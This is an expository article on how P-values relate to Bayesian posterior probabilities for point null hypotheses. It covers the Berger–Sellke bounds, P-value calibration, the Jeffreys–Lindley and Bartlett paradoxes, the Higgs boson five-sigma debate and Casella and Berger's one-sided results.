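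The sceptic could instead give the null a lower prior probability. Berger and Sellke calculate that, to get a posterior probability of 0.05 from z = 1.96, he would have to give the null a prior probability of 0.15 and use the symmetric prior least favourable to it. Berger and Delampady find that with single-peaked priors he would have to start at 0.11 or less. Most of the apparent evidence against the null would then come from his opinion before the experiment. Berger and Sellke doubt that anyone would be persuaded by a report that a null had a posterior probability of 0.05 after starting at 0.1. They add that some people would start above one half, since the null is often the established theory.

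### A bound that needs only the P-value

The bounds in the table assume normal data. *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, 2001) derives a bound that needs only the P-value, which it treats as the data. If the null is true and the test statistic is continuous, all P-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so their density is 1 throughout that range. If the null is false, P-values have some other density, f(p), and small ones should be more common than large ones. Because the density under the null is 1, f(p) is the Bayes factor against the null for someone who knows only the P-value.

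A convenient family of decreasing densities is f(p) = ξp^(ξ−1), with ξ between 0 and 1. Setting ξ = 1 gives the flat density of a true null, and smaller values of ξ pile up more P-values near 0. The sceptic may choose ξ after seeing p. The logarithm of the density is ln ξ + (ξ − 1) ln p, and its derivative with respect to ξ is 1/ξ + ln p, which is zero when ξ = −1/ln p. For this ξ, p^ξ equals 1/e, so

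largest f(p) = ξp^ξ/p = 1/(−e p ln p).

The formula holds for P-values below 1/e, or about 0.37. Above that, the sceptic's best choice is ξ = 1, which makes the bound 1. For P = 0.05 the bound is 2.46, so a null that starts at even odds still has a probability of at least 0.289. For P = 0.01 the bound is 7.99 and the minimum probability is 0.111, and for P = 0.001 the bound is 53 and the minimum probability is 0.018.

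The same bound holds for a much larger class of alternatives. Let y = −ln p, so that smaller P-values have larger y. The hazard rate of y is its density at y divided by the probability of a value greater than y. Under the null, the hazard rate is always 1. Sellke and colleagues assume that under the alternative it never increases with y. This implies that, among P-values below a threshold, the share below half that threshold does not fall as the threshold approaches 0.

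The density of y is h(y) multiplied by exp(−H), where h(y) is the hazard rate at y and H is the hazard accumulated between 0 and y. The hazard rate at every earlier point is at least h(y), so H is at least y·h(y). The null's density is e^(−y), so the Bayes factor is at most h·e^(y − yh), where h is short for h(y). This bound is largest when h = 1/y, where it equals e^(y−1)/y. Substituting −ln p for y turns this back into 1/(−e p ln p).

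The result is very close to the bound for symmetric single-peaked priors, which is 2.45 at P = 0.05 and 8.2 at P = 0.01. Sellke and colleagues take the agreement as strong support for their formula. They also tried it on tests of several means at once, using priors that favour no direction. At P = 0.05, the largest Bayes factor ranged only from 2.0 with one mean to 2.7 with thirty. With ten means and the same P-value, by contrast, the likelihood ratio for the best-fitting means is about 9,400 to 1 against the null.

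Sellke (2017), in *On the Interpretation of P-Values*, calls the formula "rough and ready" and notes that an equivalent one appeared in a 1993 paper by Vovk. He also finds that it can fail for the t-test, which estimates the standard deviation from the data, when the sample is very small. With 3 degrees of freedom (four observations) and P = 0.001, a normal prior on the standardized effect can produce a Bayes factor more than 2.5 times the maximum given by the formula. With 10 degrees of freedom, the Bayes factor exceeds that maximum by at most about a quarter for P-values between 0.05 and 0.001.

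His other case is more troubling because it could be common. Suppose researchers run a formal experiment only when preliminary data look promising, and leave those data out of the analysis. The false nulls that reach the formal stage might then all have true effects of about the same size. If these effects lie between 1.5 and 2 standard errors, a z of 1.75 in a one-sided test has a P-value of 0.04 and a Bayes factor against the null of at least 4.5, whereas the formula's maximum is 2.9. Sellke thinks it would be interesting to find fields where this happens. Until then, he would put the burden of proof on those who claim stronger evidence than the formula's maximum, since significance testing is supposed to presume the null true until shown otherwise.

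### An astronomer's records and a series of drug trials

These bounds can all be restated as frequencies, which matters to readers who reject probabilities of hypotheses. Jeffreys had remarked that his results were close to astronomers' long-standing rule that differences of up to two standard errors usually disappear when better observations arrive, while differences of three or more usually persist. Berger and Sellke imagine an astronomer who follows this rule and is surprised to learn that other scientists reject null hypotheses at z = 1.96. He searches his records for tests of hypotheses later found to be true or false. About half of the nulls were true. He then picks out the tests in which |z| was between 1.96 and 2 and counts the true nulls among them.

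Suppose a researcher tests many null hypotheses, half of them true, and looks back at those that gave a z between 1.96 and 2 in absolute value, which means a P-value just under 0.05. Berger and Sellke show that in the long run at least 22% of these nulls will be true. A true null produces a z in this range about 0.45% of the time. A false null does so most often when the true mean is 1.98 standard errors from the null value, in the middle of the range, and even then only 1.6% of the time. Among these results, false nulls can therefore outnumber true ones by at most about three and a half to one.

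The argument places no restriction on the false nulls. Their effects need not be symmetric, because the astronomer ignores the sign of z. The same applies to anyone who knows only a two-sided P-value, so for them the table's figure of 3.4 is the bound for all priors, and 6.8 cannot be reached.

Sellke and colleagues turned this idea into a simulation simple enough for an introductory class. It represents a long series of trials of experimental drugs, half of which have a negligible effect. For each drug, the program generates normal data and calculates a two-sided P-value. The user keeps only the trials with P-values very close to 0.05, e.g., from 0.049 to 0.050, and counts the ineffective drugs. They make up at least 23% of these trials, whatever effects the other drugs have, and typically close to 50%. Among trials with P-values near 0.01, the share is at least 7% and typically about 15%.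 The minimum near P = 0.05 drops to 12% if only one third of all the drugs are ineffective and rises to 35% if two thirds are.

A P-value near 0.05 can leave the null quite probable because such a result is rare when a drug is ineffective but can be almost as rare when the drug works. Ineffective drugs give a P-value between 0.04 and 0.05 exactly 1% of the time. Drugs whose true effect is two standard errors do so 3.7% of the time, which is about the highest rate for any effect size. Drugs whose true effect is four standard errors do so only about 0.5% of the time, because most of their P-values are far smaller.

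Sellke and colleagues present the simulation as showing that the problem does not depend on Bayesian reasoning. The simulation does count drugs rather than measure beliefs, but the share of ineffective drugs acts as a prior probability, and someone has to choose it. The typical figure of 50% also depends on the effects that the programmer gives to the working drugs, although the minimum does not. In a later paper, Sellke finds that if false nulls produce a median P-value between 0.01 and 0.05, the Bayes factor is usually about three quarters of the bound. At P = 0.05 that is 1.8, which would leave about 35% true nulls among the trials rather than 50%.

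### The exact result and the tail area

Berger and Sellke attribute most of the discrepancy to conditioning, meaning what the analyst takes as given. The investigator observed z = 1.96, but her P-value is based on the less precise fact that z was at least 1.96 from 0 in either direction.

A Bayesian who knew only that the P-value was p or less, and not its exact value, would agree fairly well with the P-value. The null gives this result a probability of p, and no alternative can give it a probability above 1, so the Bayes factor against the null is at most 1/p. A null that starts at even odds therefore keeps a probability of at least p/(1 + p), which is 0.048 for p = 0.05. Its probability is close to this minimum if the analyst expects a large effect whenever the null is false.

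In the example with 50 observations, the null's posterior probability depends heavily on whether the investigator knows the exact value of z. Under the prior Berger and Sellke used, the alternative gives a probability of 0.78 to a z at least 1.96 from 0. An investigator who learned only that z was in this region would calculate a Bayes factor of 0.78/0.05, or 15.7, against the null and a posterior probability of 0.06 for it. If she then learned that z was exactly 1.96, the posterior probability would rise to 0.52. It rises because a value at the edge of the region is the weakest evidence against the null that the region contains. About four fifths of the results in the region would be more than 3.29 from 0 if the alternative were true, but only 2% would be if the null were true.

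Among all the drug trials with a P-value below 0.05, at least 4.8% tested ineffective drugs, compared with at least 23% of trials with a P-value close to 0.05. Sellke and colleagues therefore call it an egregious mistake to report P = 0.049 as "P < 0.05".

Berger and Sellke illustrate the point with a weighing scale that occasionally sticks and flashes a light when it does. If the scale sticks at 100, the user knows only that the true weight is more than 100. When heavy weights count against the null, a stuck reading of 100 is stronger evidence against it than the same reading from a working scale, because the stuck scale could be holding a much heavier weight. An analyst who uses a tail area treats every reading as if the scale had stuck.

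Jeffreys had made the same complaint more sharply in a 1980 passage that Berger and Sellke quote, where he calls the arguments for P-values absurd. He says that a hypothesis that may be true is rejected because "it has not predicted something that has not happened". The null correctly implied that results beyond z = 1.96 would be rare, and no such result was observed, but the calculation still counts their low probability against the null.

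A defender of P-values can answer that calculating one discards nothing, because each two-sided P-value corresponds to exactly one distance of z from 0. A reader who sees P = 0.05 knows the distance was 1.96 and can work out the bounds above. The argument from conditioning is effective against people who read 0.05 as the probability of the null, or as odds of 19 to 1 against it, but it has less force against someone who treats the P-value as a way of reporting the observed z.

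Tail areas also cannot fully explain the discrepancy. A one-sided P-value is a tail area, but Casella and Berger (Roger, not James) found no such discrepancy when the null covers all values on one side of 0, in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem* (1987). They object that the discrepancy comes from placing a lump of prior probability on a single point.

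### What a low bound leaves open

An investigator who accepts even prior odds and the class of priors should not reject the null if its lowest possible posterior probability is 0.29. But a very low minimum is not enough to justify rejecting it, because, as Berger and Sellke acknowledge, the null's actual probability may be much higher than the minimum.

For P = 0.01, the null's minimum probability is 0.035 over all priors and 0.109 over single-peaked ones. With 50 observations, the prior that gave 0.52 earlier gives 0.22. Widening the prior raises the null's probability, which can get arbitrarily close to 1 because the Bayes factor falls towards 0. The same happens if the sample grows while the prior and z stay fixed. There is therefore no useful maximum unless the analyst limits the prior's width. Edwards, Lindman and Savage calculated upper limits, but these require a judgment about which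 effects are plausible.

Sellke and colleagues show that 0.289 is also a lower limit on a frequentist error rate, the frequency of wrongly rejecting a true null among results with comparable evidence. This is a difficulty because frequentists usually want an upper limit on their errors, and Sellke and colleagues concede that they have shown only that the rate is above 0.289. They recommend a full Bayesian or conditional frequentist analysis whenever the investigator can specify an alternative. They would definitely use the formula to check a model's fit when the investigator has no alternative in mind.

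Berger and Sellke conclude that a sensible test of a point null needs subjective information about the effect. They suggest that the investigator publish a contour graph of the Bayes factor for many combinations of prior mean and standard deviation, so that each reader can pick the combination that matches his own opinion. They consider Jeffreys's test quite suitable for those who insist on a standard one.

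They also give an example in which the minimum nearly equals the P-value and both are misleading. A single observation is drawn from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that 1% of observations fall more than 63 units from the centre, even though half fall within 1 unit. The null hypothesis is that the centre is 0, and the observation is 63.7, so the P-value is 0.01. The lowest posterior probability of the null over symmetric single-peaked priors is 0.011, but reaching it takes a prior wide enough to make a centre near 63.7 plausible. Suppose the investigator's prior for the centre, if it is not 0, is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The observation is then very improbable under both hypotheses, and almost equally so. Her posterior probability for the null is 0.50, the same as before she saw the data.

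## Sample size and the width of the prior

With the prior Berger and Sellke used, z = 1.96 from 50 observations gave the null a posterior probability of 0.52. If z stays at 1.96, that probability rises toward 1 as the sample grows, although the P-value remains 0.05. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

### The same P-value in larger samples

Let τ be the standard deviation of the alternative's prior, measured in standard deviations of one observation. The prior is then τ√n standard errors wide, so v² in the earlier formula becomes nτ² and the Bayes factor against the null is

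B = (1 + nτ²)^(−1/2) × exp[(z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²)].

Now hold z fixed and let n grow. The exponential levels off at exp(z²/2), while the first factor shrinks towards 0. In a large sample we have

B ≈ exp(z²/2)/(τ√n),

so quadrupling the sample halves the Bayes factor. At even prior odds the null's posterior probability therefore tends to 1. Starting with a lower probability for the null only delays this, provided it is above 0.

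The table uses z = 1.96 and the prior from the example, for which τ = 1.

| Observations | Observed average (standard deviations) | Bayes factor against the null | Posterior probability of the null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 1.7 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.277 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.068 | 0.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.0068 | 0.993 |

If z stays at 1.96 as the sample grows, the observed average must move towards 0. The likelihood ratio of the best-supported mean to the null stays at 6.8 to 1, but the means that fit the data better than 0 make up a smaller share of the prior, falling from about a fifth with 50 observations to 1.6% with 10,000. Nearly all the rest of the prior is on effects so large that 10,000 observations would have given a much bigger z.

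*History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021) collects passages in which Jeffreys explained this as a choice between two coincidences. If there is no effect, an investigator should expect an estimate close to 0 relative to its standard error. If there is an effect, and it could have been anywhere in a long range, an estimate so close to 0 is a remarkable coincidence. A larger sample makes the standard error smaller and the coincidence more remarkable.

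The British statistician Dennis Lindley gave the paradox its name. *A Statistical Paradox* (Lindley, 1957) describes an investigator who is 95% confident that the parameter differs from its null value and also has a 95% belief that it equals that value. Lindley spread the alternative's prior evenly over an interval, which was one standard deviation long in his main numerical example. He wrote that the conflict would then need about 10,000 observations, but his table gives the null a probability of only 0.854 at 10,000 observations and 0.949 at 100,000. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) reports that with the normal prior used here, the null reaches 0.95 at 16,818 observations. Lindley's prior needs about six times as many because it puts more of its probability close to the null value.

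Lindley said that the result was not essentially new and credited Jeffreys. Wagenmakers and Ly trace it through 16 articles and two books that Jeffreys published from 1935 on. In 1936 Jeffreys tabulated the z at which data begin to count against the null in one kind of problem, which was 2.04 for 100 observations and 3.33 for 100,000. Because this threshold rises so slowly, he expected to disagree with Fisher only "once in a blue moon".

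Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, thinks this was too optimistic, since studies in genetics and on social media now use millions of observations. The conflict requires both a large sample and a z between the fixed threshold of 1.96 and the higher one at which the Bayes factor reaches 1, which is 3.7 for a million observations and the prior used here. About 5% of true nulls will give such a z, compared with about 0.1% of effects drawn from the prior.

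### Widening the prior

Lindley's formula left out the length of the interval over which he spread the prior, a slip that the statistician M. S. Bartlett corrected within the year. In the corrected formula, the null's posterior probability depends on that length. If the interval covers the whole number line, that probability is 1 whatever the data are, which Bartlett called a "silly answer".

The Bayes factor depends on the sample size and the prior's width only through nτ², so making the prior ten times as wide has the same effect as making the sample 100 times as large. In the next table, the sample stays at 50 observations and z at 1.96.

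| Standard deviation of the prior (τ) | Bayes factor against the null | Posterior probability of the null |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| 0.24 | 2.1 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.0097 | 0.99 |

Most of the probability in a prior with a standard deviation of 10 lies on effects of several standard deviations, which the data exclude. Only about 2% lies on means that fit the data better than 0 does. For the prior with a standard deviation of 0.24, the share is 49%, which is almost all of the probability on positive means.

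The evidence changes direction at a prior width somewhere between 0.24 and 1. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) gives an equation for this width and describes the effect as more troubling than Lindley's paradox, because it makes Bayesians disagree with each other at ordinary sample sizes. In the example, the change comes at a width of 0.91. An analyst who chooses 0.5 gets a Bayes factor of 1.6 against the null, while one who chooses 2 gets 0.48, which favors the null. On Kass and Raftery's scale, neither result is worth more than a bare mention.

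The width of the prior can matter more than that in a large sample. Jeffreys's one practical example of the paradox concerned the orbit of Venus, where 12,319 observations showed an excess motion of 3.5 standard errors. A real excess would have contradicted Einstein's law of gravitation. The P-value was about 0.0004, but Jeffreys judged the excess more likely to be a random error, and Wagenmakers and Ly put the Bayes factor at about 6 to 1 in favour of the null. Sample size alone cannot account for this, because the threshold for that many observations in Jeffreys's 1936 table is about 3 standard errors, and a prior with τ = 1 would give a Bayes factor of 4 against the null. His prior presumably allowed for a much wider range of possible motions.

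Lovric insists that Lindley's paradox and Bartlett's are separate phenomena, the first arising from more data and the second from vaguer priors, and criticizes a 1993 paper in which Robert defined Lindley's paradox as Bartlett's. He relies partly on the lack of a term for the prior's width in Lindley's equation, but that term was left out by mistake, so its absence is weak evidence of what Lindley meant. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, because a prior of sensible width avoids Bartlett's silly answer but doesn't stop the null's probability from rising with the sample size when z is fixed.

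### Changing the threshold

Lindley blamed the fixed significance level. He argued that a measure of doubt about a hypothesis should be as stable as a yard, which is the same length today and tomorrow. A 5% significance level is not stable in this way, because its meaning depends on the sample size.

The statistician I. J. Good made this point without a prior. In Wagenmakers and Ly's version of his example, a bag holds ten balls, and the null hypothesis is that five of them are white. An investigator draws one ball at a time and puts it back. If she gets 120 white balls in 200 draws, the P-value is about 0.006, and the result is 56 times as probable with six white balls in the bag as with five. If she gets 429 in 780 draws, the P-value is the same, but the result is about equally probable with five or six. With 9,690 in 19,000 draws, the P-value is again 0.006, and the likelihood ratio favours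 five over six by more than 10¹³⁰ to 1.

A frequentist can reply, as Wagenmakers and Ly acknowledge, that this investigator should have used a likelihood ratio as her test statistic. The example also depends on the gap between five balls and six. When the parameter can take any value, rivals can lie arbitrarily close to the null, and the best-fitting one has exp(z²/2) times the null's likelihood at every sample size. Producing the same conflict then requires a prior that gives weight to values farther from the null.

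Neyman and Pearson's theory does not require a fixed significance level. An investigator testing at the 5% level will detect a true mean of 0.4 standard deviations 43% of the time with 20 observations and 98% of the time with 100. With 1,000 observations she will practically never miss it, yet she will still reject a true null 5% of the time. If she then raises her threshold from 1.96 to 6.3 standard errors, both error rates fall below one in a billion. Pearson, discussing an earlier paper of Lindley's in 1953, called it "quite legitimate" to lower the significance level as the sample grows.

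Good proposed a rule of thumb that adjusts the P-value instead, by standardizing it to a sample of 100. He multiplied it by √(n/100), which resembles the √n in the Bayes factor, and capped the result at one half. A P-value of 0.05 becomes 0.035 with 50 observations, 0.16 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 10,000. The rule seems not to have attracted a following, according to the physicist Robert Cousins (2013) in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*. He also points out a difficulty with balancing the two error rates. The investigator above could balance them because she had a particular effect in mind. If the alternative includes effects arbitrarily close to 0, no test can detect them all, and she has to decide how much weight each deserves.

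Those weights amount to a prior. Jeffreys showed that if half of all nulls are true and the real effects follow the analyst's prior, rejecting the null whenever the Bayes factor against it exceeds 1 minimizes the total number of errors. For the prior with τ = 1, this threshold corresponds to a z of 2.0 with 50 observations, 2.6 with 1,000 and 3.0 with 10,000. A frequentist can therefore avoid the paradox by lowering the significance level as the sample grows, but she needs nearly the same information as the Bayesian to decide how much to lower it.

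### Restricting the prior

Robert sees the paradox mainly as a warning to Bayesians about diffuse priors, especially improper ones, which spread over an infinite range and do not add up to 1. He finds nothing paradoxical in Bartlett's result, because an analyst who has no idea what the effect would be if it existed has only one definite hypothesis, the null, and should not expect the data to make her abandon it for an undefined one. He regards this as a reason to prohibit improper priors in tests of point nulls.

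That prohibition leaves open how wide a proper prior should be. Bartlett suggested making its width proportional to 1/√n, reasoning that researchers plan large samples when they expect small effects. The prior then covers the same number of standard errors at every sample size, and the Bayes factor depends only on z. The statistician David Cox later suggested something similar because he thought it unrealistic to put much prior probability far from the null when the only serious possibilities are usually close to it.

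Wagenmakers and Ly object that under Bartlett's proposal the data could never strongly support a null. For example, a prior 1.7 standard errors wide gives a Bayes factor of 2.1 against the null at z = 1.96. With the same prior, an observed average of exactly 0 gives a Bayes factor of 0.51, which raises the null's probability from 0.5 to only 0.66, whether the sample contains 50 observations or 50 million. They add that many samples are large for reasons unrelated to the expected effect, such as cheap online surveys or generous funding.

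In 1993 Robert proposed raising the alternative's prior probability as its prior distribution widens, which yields answers close to the P-value. In a passage Lovric quotes, he later disowned the method as mathematically flawed. Jeffreys had anticipated both kinds of remedy in 1937 and called it absurd to let the null's prior probability depend on the number of observations.

Analysts can also easily call a prior too wide after seeing a small effect. Wagenmakers and Ly note that if analysts could always narrow the prior afterwards, no data could count in favour of a null. Their objection does not apply to someone who had good reason to expect a small effect beforehand. A prior with τ = 1 gives an effect larger than one standard deviation about a one in three chance, which would be an unusual belief about most treatments. For an investigator who expected a small effect, much of the support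 for the null in the first table comes from predictions of large effects that she would never have made.

### Different questions

Robert also argues that there was no reason to expect the two methods to agree, since only the posterior probability compares the null with an alternative. He adds that a fixed z in a growing sample is of no statistical interest. If the true mean is 0.277, z will be around 28 with 10,000 observations, and the P-value and the null's posterior probability will both be close to 0. If the null is true, z keeps fluctuating and does not settle at 1.96.

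This reassures an investigator following one study as it grows, but it doesn't help a reader comparing two finished studies, with 50 and 10,000 observations, that both report P = 0.05. Lindley held the significance level fixed because he wanted to know whether it meant the same thing in different circumstances. Cousins grants that the methods calculate different quantities but calls this a trivial resolution. He says many people still find it unnerving that two "hypothesis tests" of the same data can disagree so much.

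Wagenmakers and Ly make the argument more persuasive by separating the question of whether there is an effect from the question of its direction. They analyse three data sets, of 20, 82 and 332 observations, with the same prior. In each, the probability that the effect is negative, if there is one, is 0.02, and the one-sided P-value is between 0.016 and 0.020. But the Bayes factor in favour of an effect is 2 for the smallest data set, 1 for the next and 0.5 for the largest. The same Bayesian can therefore be confident that an effect would be positive while coming to doubt that there is one. The P-value is close to the probability that an effect would be negative, but it misleads readers who use it to judge whether there is an effect.

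The econometrician Aris Spanos thinks the question should be how large an effect the data warrant. In *Who Should Be Afraid of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox?* (2013), he calls it a fallacy to treat a rejection as the same evidence for a particular alternative whatever the sample size. He accuses Bayesians and likelihoodists of the opposite fallacy, reading a lack of evidence against the null as evidence for it. He and Mayo recommend following a test with a "severity" calculation. To assess the claim that the mean exceeds 0.1, for instance, the investigator calculates the probability of a smaller average than the one observed if the mean were exactly 0.1. For z = 1.96, this probability is 0.89 with 50 observations, so the claim has passed a fairly severe test. With 10,000 observations it is practically 0, and the largest value that the mean can be said to exceed with a severity of 0.9 is about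 0.007.

Severity prevents researchers from mistaking a small effect in a large sample for a large effect. Robert objects that Spanos never defines evidence and that the method depends on a judgment about which discrepancies matter. The method also doesn't address Lindley's question of how strongly to believe that the effect is exactly 0.

### Particle physics and the Higgs boson

Cousins argues that increasing the sample size is only one way to produce the paradox. It depends on the standard error being much larger than any range of values the null covers and much smaller than the range the alternative covers. The Bayes factor against the null is then roughly exp(z²/2) times the ratio of the standard error to the prior's width. Physicists call this ratio the Ockham factor because it penalizes a vague alternative.

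One of his examples is a search in the 1980s for a forbidden decay of a particle called the kaon. Earlier experiments had ruled out a rate above about 1 in 10⁸, and the new one aimed to reach 1 in 10¹². If a physicist takes the first number as the width of her prior and the second as the standard error, the Ockham factor is 1/10,000. A result of four standard errors would then give a Bayes factor against the null of about 0.3, which slightly favours the null despite a one-sided P-value of 0.00003. Five standard errors would give a factor of about 27. Such an experiment combines many kinds of calibration data, so it has no obvious n, which makes it hard to apply Good's rule or use a prior worth one observation.

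On 4 July 2012, two teams at the CERN laboratory announced a new particle that appeared to be the long-sought Higgs boson. Their evidence reached about "five sigma", a one-sided P-value of roughly 1 in 3.5 million. Six days later the Bayesian statistician Tony O'Hagan, prompted by a question from Lindley, wrote to a Bayesian mailing list. In *Higgs Boson*, he recounts asking why physicists required such extreme evidence and whether anyone had told them that relying on frequentist analysis was bad science. He also asked whether even this P-value could be illusory. He wrote that with enough data a test can nearly always reject a null, because the parameter never exactly equals its null value, and that the collider had produced an enormous amount of data.

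The letter's wording was deliberately provocative, and it drew more than 30 substantive replies. Mayo recalls in *Higgs Discovery two years on* (2014) that she was fairly sure the letter was a joke. Respondents told O'Hagan that computers discard almost all of the collider's 40 million events a second and that the final samples contained only tens to thousands of events. They gave three reasons for the five-sigma rule: physicists look for a signal in many places, the equipment may have unnoticed faults, and earlier claimed discoveries had not held up. One respondent, quoted in *More on statistical reasoning and Higgs* (2012), called the rule an "unfortunate tradition" that journal editors apply more readily than physicists do.

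O'Hagan feared that a trivial departure from a false null might look impressive, whereas in Lindley's paradox a significant result can favour a null that may be exactly true. Neither problem seems to threaten the Higgs result. At five standard errors, the likelihood ratio for the best-supported signal against the null is about 270,000 to 1, so only a prior about 270,000 standard errors wide would cancel it. Theory predicted the strength of the signal, and the observed strength roughly agreed, so a prior five standard errors wide would be reasonable. It gives a Bayes factor of about 30,000 against the null. The particle's mass was not known in advance, but spreading the prior evenly over 500 possible masses would divide this factor by 500 at most, leaving at least about 60 to 1 against the null.

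O'Hagan concluded that the five-sigma rule is a "fudge" for risks that physicists can't quantify, and that a proper Bayesian analysis would have been very demanding but worth attempting. Cousins observes that physicists already publish most of what a reader needs for a rough Bayesian analysis. The estimate, confidence interval and P-value they report together give z and the standard error, and the reader can supply the prior's width. He doubts that most physicists would arrive at the Ockham factor that a full calculation would give, but he isn't convinced that a Bayes factor with an arbitrary standard width would communicate the result better.

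## Whether the prior mass on an exact null creates the conflict

Casella and Roger Berger attributed the sharp disagreement between posterior probabilities and P-values to the prior mass on the exact null. Their paper appeared in the same journal issue as James Berger and Sellke's, and the journal printed comments on both papers by six statisticians and a rejoinder from each pair.

Suppose the investigator in the example with 50 observations removes the spike of prior probability at 0 but keeps her normal prior, centred on 0 with the standard deviation of one observation. The prior probability that the mean is exactly 0 is now zero, so she tests whether it is 0 or less instead. For z = 1.96, the posterior probability of that hypothesis is 0.026, and the one-sided P-value is 0.025. With the spike, the posterior probability that the mean is exactly 0 was 0.52 for the same data.

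### A null that covers half the line

Casella and Berger tested the null hypothesis that a parameter θ is no greater than 0. They thought most experimenters hope to show that a new treatment is better, not merely that it differs. They used a single observation x from a distribution centred on θ. They assumed that its density is symmetric and has a monotone likelihood ratio, meaning that a larger x shifts the likelihood ratio towards the larger of any two values of θ. The normal distribution meets both conditions.

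They wanted priors that treat the two hypotheses alike, so they considered priors symmetric about 0 with a single peak there. They proved that, for a positive x, the smallest posterior probability such a prior can give the null equals the one-sided P-value.

As with the two-sided bounds, it is enough to find the flat prior, from −k to k, that is worst for the null, because every symmetric single-peaked prior is a mixture of flat ones. For normal data, with k measured in standard errors, the null's posterior probability is

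[Φ(z + k) − Φ(z)]/[Φ(z + k) − Φ(z − k)].

When z is 1.645, the one-sided P-value is 0.05. The formula gives the null a posterior probability of 0.18 for k = 1, 0.078 for k = 2, 0.055 for k = 3 and 0.050 for k = 5. The probability falls as k grows because widening the prior adds a thin strip of values at each end, and the strip at k fits a positive z better than the strip at −k does. The monotone likelihood ratio guarantees that this advantage grows with k, so each widening favours the alternative more than the last. As k grows without limit, the numerator approaches 1 − Φ(z), the P-value, and the denominator approaches 1.

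The Cauchy distribution is symmetric, but its heavy tails violate the second condition. For an observation of 5, the P-value is 0.063, while the lowest posterior probability of the null over flat priors is 0.044, which occurs at k = 7.5. For an observation of 10, the P-value is 0.032 and the lowest posterior probability is 0.020. Once k is far larger than the observation, increasing it further adds strips at both ends of the prior that fit the data about equally badly, so the null's probability rises back towards the P-value. Some priors in the class therefore give the null a posterior probability below the P-value, which is why Casella and Berger say that P-values do not always overstate the evidence.

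The result depends on the class of priors. If the prior need not have a single peak, it can put half its probability on 2 and half on −2, which gives the null a probability of only 0.0014 when z = 1.645. Moving the two points farther apart brings this probability arbitrarily close to 0. The result also changes if the prior density jumps at 0. If the density just below 0 is three times the density just above, the null's probability approaches 0.14 rather than 0.05 as the prior widens.

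### Moving the null's probability to one point

Casella and Berger then returned to an exact null, θ = 0, and gave it a prior probability of one half. They kept the alternative that θ is greater than 0. For x = 1.645, with a standard error of 1, the P-value is still 0.05, but the lowest posterior probability of the null, over all priors on the positive values, is now 0.21.

They also showed that the spike favours the null more than any other way of distributing its prior probability. Suppose an analyst gives half her prior probability to values of 0 or less and can distribute that half among them freely. When x is positive, 0 fits the data best of these values, so she maximizes the null's posterior probability by putting the entire half there. Casella and Berger doubted that any prior with a spike at one point could be impartial.

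For the 50 observations, if the alternative is the positive half of the normal prior and the null is its mirror image on the negative side, the null's posterior probability is 0.026. If the null's half of the prior moves to exactly 0 and nothing else changes, the probability is 0.36.

This is a good argument against using a spike to represent the hypothesis that the treatment is useless or harmful, because the spike then misstates what the investigator believes about harmful effects. It is weaker against someone whose hypothesis is that the treatment does nothing. All the prior probability of that hypothesis must go on an effect of exactly zero, and the only question is how much to assign. One half may be too much, but symmetry between positive and negative effects cannot show whether it is.

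### The published discussion

John Pratt, one of the commentators, had written in 1965 that one-sided P-values are usually close to posterior probabilities, and he thought the new paper added little. He pointed out that the minimum posterior probability requires an infinitely wide prior, and that real opinions are seldom like that, so actual posterior probabilities may be well above the P-value. James Dickey went further and read the paper as support for Berger and Sellke, since under its main theorems every reasonable prior gives the null a posterior probability above the P-value. Casella and Berger replied that they had claimed only that the P-value lies inside or on the edge of the range of reasonable posterior probabilities.

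Carl Morris illustrated the problem with an election in which a candidate, Mr Allen, wants to know whether he is ahead. Allen's party has always received between 40% and 60% of the vote for the office and has won about half the time, so Morris used a normal prior for Allen's support, centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Morris then compared three polls with nearly the same P-value.

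In their rejoinder, Berger and Sellke applied Morris's data to a different example. An experimenter compares two new treatments in pairs of patients and records which treatment does better in each pair. She thinks there is an even chance that neither treatment works, which would make the true share of pairs favoring each treatment 50%. If there is an effect, her prior for that share is the same as Morris's.

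| Sample size | Observed share | One-sided P-value | Probability that Allen is not ahead (no spike) | Probability that neither treatment works (spike of one half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 0.021 | 0.204 | 0.436 |
| 200 | 57.5% | 0.020 | 0.047 | 0.302 |
| 2,000 | 52.3% | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.387 |

The smallest poll shows that a P-value can be misleading even when the prior has no spike at the null. The posterior probability that Allen is not ahead is about ten times the P-value because a result of 75% would be surprising even if he had a typical lead. If his true support were 55%, a poll of 20 voters would show 75% or more only 5.7% of the time. Morris concluded that the P-value is close to the posterior probability only when the study has good power, meaning a good chance of detecting effects of the size the investigator expects.

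High power does not remove the conflict when the prior has a spike at the null. With 2,000 pairs, the study would almost certainly detect a true share of 55%, yet the null's posterior probability is 0.387. Casella and Berger found the contrast in Morris's example very illuminating. If the P-value stays the same, a larger sample brings the null's posterior probability down towards the P-value when there is no spike, but eventually pushes it towards 1 when there is one.

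Stephen Vardeman objected to placing a spike of prior probability on the exact null at all. He did not believe that any scientist, asked to sketch her beliefs about a constant such as the speed of light, would draw a curve with a lump at the current best value. In his view, competent scientists treat their theories as convenient fictions, and their reluctance to abandon one reflects what they would lose by changing it. An analyst can include this in a loss function. For instance, if the loss from keeping a theory grows with the square of its error, she may sensibly keep one that she is certain is not exactly right. Casella and Berger said that Vardeman's views were perhaps the closest to their own.

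I. J. Good thought the two papers answered different questions. When a scientist has already claimed that a treatment is better than the standard one, Good would usually test a null of exactly no effect against a positive effect. He thought this showed the scientist more respect than using a null that allows the treatment to be harmful. David Hinkley observed that in many situations nobody believes the null, but that nulls have quite high prior probabilities when an analyst is checking whether a model fits.

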